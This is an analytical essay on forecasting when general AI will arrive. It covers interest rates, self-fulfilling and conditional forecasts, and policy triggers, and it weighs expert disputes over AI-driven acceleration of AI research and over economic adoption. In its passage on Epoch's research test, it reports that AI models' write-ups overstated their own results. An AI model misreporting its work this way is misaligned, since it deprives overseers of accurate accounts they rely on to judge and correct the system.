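Bond markets offer another implicit forecast, one that doesn't come from technology companies. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish make this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know. If people expect AI to make them much richer, or to kill them, they have less reason to save for the future, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

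The usual formula for this is

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%. At the start of 2023, real rates on 30-year US government bonds were below 2%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or the market was badly wrong. Anyone confident that the market was wrong could make money by betting that rates would rise.

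How strong this evidence is depends on what probability it is supposed to rule out. Suppose there is a probability *p* that, before a bond matures in *T* years, AI makes its owner either so rich that the repayment hardly matters or dead. The bond is then worth only 1 − *p* of its normal price, and its yearly return has to rise by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to compensate:

| Chance of such an outcome before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
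|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

If investors generally saw a 50% chance of extremely rapid growth or extinction within ten years, the rise in interest rates would be hard to miss, but the effect of a 10% chance within thirty years would be hard to distinguish from the other things that move rates. Even in the first case, rates would only be evidence about those two outcomes, and AGI could meet most definitions without causing either.

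Critics reply that few bond traders have thought carefully about AGI, and that the few who expect it soon can't move a market worth tens of trillions of dollars. The bet is also unattractive because it may take years to pay off, and people who expect extinction don't expect to be alive to spend their winnings. A more serious objection is that the prospect of AGI might make people save more, which would push interest rates down. A worker who expects a machine to take their job in 2032, for example, has a good reason to save now.

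In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US interest rates tended to fall around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and to stay lower for weeks. According to the formula, investors responded to better AI by expecting slower growth or by thinking extreme outcomes less likely. They may instead have been saving in case they lost their jobs, which would mean the formula leaves out something important.

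A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because heavy borrowing can push up rates whether or not anyone expects AGI. The largest cloud companies, for example, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Interest rates are therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. They suggest that in early 2023 most investors, like most AI researchers, weren't expecting explosive growth soon.

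### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People make some decisions in response to forecasts, so a forecast can help cause or prevent the event it predicts. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that caused the events it foretold.

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped bring about what it predicted. Gordon Moore's observation about chips became a target for the industry, and from the 1990s the official technology plans of American chip makers used it as their baseline. Companies that fell behind the target expected to lose to those that kept up. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The industry could meet the target only because physics allowed it, and a similar agreement among aircraft makers to double the speed of aircraft every two years would have failed.

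OpenAI has set a similar target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said that it had met an earlier goal of an automated "research intern". The target deserves some weight, because OpenAI is directing staff and chips towards it and has met one before. But the company also decides what counts as an intern or a researcher, and it has an incentive to declare success on time. The date may prove right partly because OpenAI chooses to apply the term "automated researcher" to whatever system it has by then.

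Belief can also speed up a whole industry. Fisher and Severini trace this idea to the science-fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would do whatever it took to build superintelligent machines first, because the winner would gain so much. On their account, the belief that AI will transform society reinforces itself by putting pressure on companies and countries to get there first. A company that hears that a rival expects AGI in 2028 may order more chips, which makes AGI in 2028 more likely.

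Expectations about the future can also shape present decisions. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They probably would not have proposed this if they had expected superintelligence in 2060.

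Members of the US Congress have also responded to short timelines. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI.

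Publishing a forecast can make it wrong if people react to it. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it imposes limits, and the government will impose limits whenever the leading forecast is 50% or more. Any forecast of at least 50% would then lower the true chance to 20%, while any lower forecast would leave it at 60%, so no published number would be accurate.

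The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that this problem disappears when people react gradually. Suppose instead that each percentage point in the published forecast leads to enough regulation to lower the true chance by half a point. A published forecast of *p* percent is then correct when *p* = 60 − 0.5*p*, which gives 40%. To find that number, however, forecasters have to know how governments and companies will react, which may be harder to predict than the technology.

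### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by giving separate forecasts for different choices. A forecast of "a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 without limits and 20% with them" still applies whatever the government decides. A reader who thinks limits have a 25% chance gets an overall figure of 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60%, or 50%. A reader who thinks they have a 75% chance gets 30%. The two readers disagree only about politics, which their overall figures alone would not show.

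Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because a government that learns AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some date still doesn't know whether anything it does would change that chance. Drucker had a similar view of planning. He wrote that short-run decisions largely create the long run, so he didn't think it was something to wait for.

It is easy to misread a conditional forecast as a statement about cause and effect. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where AI advances quickly and one where it advances slowly, and governments are much more likely to impose limits in the first:

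| | Fast world | Slow world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments impose limits | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 with limits | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 without limits | 90% | 10% |

Limits make AGI less likely in both worlds, but the correct conditional forecast is 41% if governments impose limits and 26% if they don't, because limits are a sign that AI is advancing quickly. A minister who took the difference between those numbers as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that limits make AGI more likely. The effect is how much the chance of AGI would change if the government imposed limits and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can fully check an estimate of that effect, since only one of the two policies will happen.

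### Triggers for action

Governments don't have to settle on a date if they can decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. Sarma and colleagues advise them to choose observable triggers for reconsidering those plans. Their examples include AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They think either would require people to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines.

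The first trigger may be close. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours. Starting from the 27 hours of November 2026, time horizons would reach 80 hours in about six months at the recent pace, or about 11 months at the older, slower one. The second trigger is much harder to observe, because AI companies hold most of the data on how they do their research.

Different policies need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. They think help for workers can mostly wait until AI measurably affects jobs, provided governments have already built the system for delivering it. Support for research and training should continue whatever people believe about timelines.

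They are wary, however, of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of them changed policy much on its own. People argue about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it. Companies can also optimize for the measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that prediction loss, which OpenAI suggested as the measure for its proposed limits, is easy to game.

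Triggers also have to leave enough time to act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long. A government that wanted the measures in force before AI could do a year's work (2,000 hours) would therefore have to act when horizons reached about 62 hours, which would happen in the spring of 2027. If horizons doubled every seven months, it could wait until they reached about 340 hours. To choose a sensible trigger, the government needs some forecast of how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't need a date for AGI.

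## The dispute over how near general AI is

The best-known forecasts of late 2026 differ by more than a decade, partly because they are about different events. Most are about when AI will reach a certain ability, but Mowshowitz notes that people also forecast when it will be too late for them to change what happens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). His guest Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave one in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Two other guests, Daniel Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil, gave theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The forecasts of DeepMind's founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis come from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) and The Free Press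 Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | One in three within a year |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which does the cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
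| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 50% by 2040 |

Christiano and Kokotajlo assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development down.

Several of these forecasts could all come true. By the end of 2027, AI might do the thinking that most people do, as Legg expects, but still leave enough undone that full automation takes until 2040. Hassabis sets a far higher standard for AGI than Legg. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hardly any human could pass that test, so a system that fails it might still meet most definitions of AGI.

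Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether AI more competent than any expert will arrive before 2029, but less than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo considers its arrival by then at least 2.5 times as likely as Erdil does, while Erdil considers its non-arrival at least 1.6 times as likely as Kokotajlo does. Both think that even Erdil's lower estimate of the probability of arrival is high enough to require a serious plan.

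Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Within a few months he had changed his mind. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months, and that expert-level AI in every other field will follow soon after.

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits views like Patel's into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research and so speed it up, this will quickly produce AI far better than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and society will change radically very soon after that. Williams points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so someone can accept the direction but doubt the speed and scale. Sarma and colleagues find that the dispute depends on similar questions: how quickly AI's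 abilities will grow, how far current approaches can go, and how fast society will change.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

AI companies now give a lot of their research to AI. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

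These numbers measure tasks rather than the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a far higher number by starting from METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

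1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must be improving three times as fast.
2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
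3. Ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement further.

She estimates, allowing for uncertainty at each step, that AI may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The researchers' own informal estimate is 12 times as fast. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The calculation depends heavily on its starting point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. The first two steps then give a speed-up of about three instead of nine. Anyone who finds it implausible that AI makes researchers ten times as fast also has a reason to think AI caused less of the acceleration than METR supposes. METR considered other causes and was confident that faster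 growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

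A month or so later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Under that broad definition the two statements are compatible, since AI can help a lot with each of those jobs while something else limits the overall pace. The company also had different incentives, because a dangerous acceleration would be an awkward finding in a safety report but sounds impressive in an interview.

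Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

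These are serious failures, but the samples are tiny. A comparison with typical human researchers given the same budget on Epoch's task would also help, since most people who try to invent a better training method probably fail too.

Patel thinks AI research mostly needs less originality than this. AI companies want recipes that work, even if no one understands why, so trying a huge number of modest ideas should help them much more than it helps mathematicians, for whom a new theory often matters more than an answer. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models. Researchers had already identified its main ingredient, a technique called attention, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have combined the pieces two years earlier. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding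 new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either.

This argument is persuasive about small improvements but less so about speed. Each idea still needs an expensive test, so an AI system with many good ideas would have to wait for chips to test them on. A trick that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one.

In a note on Anthropic's figures, Narayanan objects to the whole chain of inferences. He argues that AI can complete tasks without automating the process they belong to, that companies can automate a process without making faster progress, and that faster progress need not turn into an explosion. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify, while people do the work in between, which is hard to formalize but essential. He therefore predicts that even automating 100% of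 the tasks in most intellectual jobs wouldn't produce a sudden change.

That prediction could face a good test by the end of 2028, when AI may well be doing nearly every separate task at the leading companies. If progress is still running at about its 2026 pace, Kokotajlo should push his dates much later, since he thinks AI will probably fully automate AI research in 2027. If the pace has doubled again without a matching increase in compute, Narayanan should give up the idea that people will remain the bottleneck. Repeating Epoch's test would also help, but each round needs a newly invented method that the models have not encountered. Outsiders would also need to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

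Even then, Kokotajlo and Erdil could still disagree about how far the acceleration will go. Erdil describes a "software-only singularity", in which better AI uses a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data so efficiently that ten years of progress might take six months. He gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and doesn't think the evidence justifies a higher estimate. Nobody could tell from a doubling of the pace alone whether such an explosion had begun or the gains would soon run out.

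### Whether test results carry over to real work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, when the standard reply to high test scores was that AI failed at almost any real job, the best agent had just scored 2.5% on the index. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

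This is some of the best evidence that progress on tests carries over to work, because clients had paid people to do these projects. The odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, from about 1:39 to about 7:10. At that pace, the success rate would reach 95% by the end of 2027. Two measurements are a poor basis for a trend, but anyone who used the first to dismiss AI in 2025 should take the second seriously.

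However, a freelance project is much easier to hand over than a job, because an employee has to find out what needs doing, remember what went wrong last time and learn which colleague to ask.

Sceptics of present methods rely on this difference. They argue that general intelligence is the ability to learn new things quickly, and that a large stock of skills can't replace it. Current AI learns extremely inefficiently. A teenager has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while a leading model trains on trillions. After training, the model itself doesn't change until its developer trains it again. It can keep notes, but these would leave out much of what a new employee learns in six months in an office, including hundreds of exceptions and preferences that nobody would think to write down.

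Companies can train AI on more kinds of work, but each kind needs either examples or a way to score attempts, and many jobs offer few of either. So AI could pass one test after another, and even take over freelance work category by category, without getting any better at learning. If that is right, more compute will produce a system with more skills that still can't handle situations its developers didn't prepare it for.

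This is a strong argument against extrapolating from test scores to a date for AGI, but it doesn't justify the most extreme conclusion people draw from it, that AGI has less than a one in a thousand chance of arriving before 2033. To be that confident, someone would have to be almost certain both that AGI needs a new way of learning and that nobody, with or without AI's help, will find one in six years.

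The leading models' rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the sceptics. Its environments come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules by trial and error, the kind of learning that sceptics say AI lacks. They can fairly reply that a person can learn one of these environments in minutes but needs months to learn a job.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts a good part of the sceptics' case. He has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities make AI less productive at work, and he thinks people who expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work misunderstand what automating a job involves. Kokotajlo thinks these weaknesses, including AI's need for so much data, will disappear fairly quickly once AI has automated AI research.

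Much depends on whether AI can automate AI research before it can learn as people do. Sceptics have reason to doubt that it can, because researchers constantly learn from experiments that nobody has run before. But an AI research company can measure many of its results automatically and retrain its models on them, which a hospital or a law firm can't easily do.

The clearest evidence against the sceptics would be an AI agent that joins an unfamiliar workplace and improves over several months as a new employee does, without its developer retraining it. If that happens by late 2028, the sceptics' argument about learning will be much weaker. Early forecasts would be less plausible if AI scores above 90% on freelance projects and companies still can't trust it with a whole job.

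Erdil has made two narrower predictions for 2027: AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online shop with a vast range of games, and AI that can control robots doing simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If both fail, AI will be learning unfamiliar things more slowly than even Erdil expected, and his median forecast is 2040. If both succeed, that will count against the sceptics but won't do much to decide between Erdil and Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027.

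Most definitions based on performance would count a system that does every office job as AGI, even if it learned its skills slowly from enormous amounts of data. Someone who defines intelligence as fast learning could consistently disagree, and no result would settle the question.

### How fast capability becomes economic change

AI can become worth using long before it is reliable. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $600 for a project, while an attempt by AI costs $50 and checking the result costs $100. Trying AI first and hiring the freelancer if it fails costs $150 plus the chance of failure times $600:

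| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with $600 for the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $735 | Dearer |
| 21% | $624 | Slightly dearer |
| 41.3% | $502 | Cheaper |

With these invented prices, AI becomes worth trying at a success rate of 25%. If many clients face similar prices, demand could jump when a new model passes that rate, even though it is only somewhat better than the last one. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue is consistent with this.

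Narayanan and Kapoor expect wider economic change to be much slower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they class AI with electricity and the internet, using "normal" even for technologies that transformed society. They contrast this with utopian and dystopian visions of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In their view, the effects of a new ability depend on people building useful products with it and on organisations, laws and habits adapting, which can take decades.

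The view of AI as normal technology is compatible with AI continuing to improve. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also warn that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model isn't enough to refute it.

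Programming is the best place to test the theory, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more software, though. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

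This can happen because coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36% of the work, and deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and selling make up the rest. Making coding 2.8 times as fast then increases releases by 30%, the increase the researchers found. Making it infinitely fast would increase them by only 56%. To increase releases further, AI has to speed up the other 64%, which is the work Narayanan expects people to keep doing.

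He treats programming as a precedent for AI research. A year ago, many people thought software output would grow enormously once AI could write nearly all the code. He writes that many teams have now reached that point but ship products only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is unclear. He also describes a "production-progress paradox" in science, where individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse, because people who consult similar models may end up with similar ideas.

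The precedent is useful but may not hold for long. Factory owners got little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, and software companies have had only a year or so to reorganise around AI. Downloads are a poor measure of what new software is worth, because people have limited time to use it and much of the new code may go into private tools that nobody downloads. AI research also differs from commercial software because a better model can be valuable to the company that built it before any customer has seen it.

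A productivity boom in 2027 and 2028 would be much stronger evidence in this dispute than ordinary growth. Output per hour in the United States usually grows by about 2% a year. If it grew twice as fast in both years, and fastest in the industries that use AI most, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to admit that organisations can adapt faster than they thought. Ordinary growth would support them only weakly, because Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts in every field is as late as 2030, and he could expect the economic effects to come later still. A rise in software releases and their use would be an earlier sign than national statistics, which also reflect recessions and interest rates.

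No economic data would settle all of this disagreement. If AI remade the economy over thirty years, one side could call AI a normal technology, as electricity was, and the other could call the change the greatest transformation in history. This disagreement is partly the dispute Fisher and Severini describe over how to read history.

The dispute is also partly about what people should want. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is good because it helps people stay in control of AI, and he suggests that governments regulate fully closed loops of AI self-improvement rather than how much compute companies use. If governments did this and change turned out to be slow, nobody could be sure how fast it would have been without the rules.
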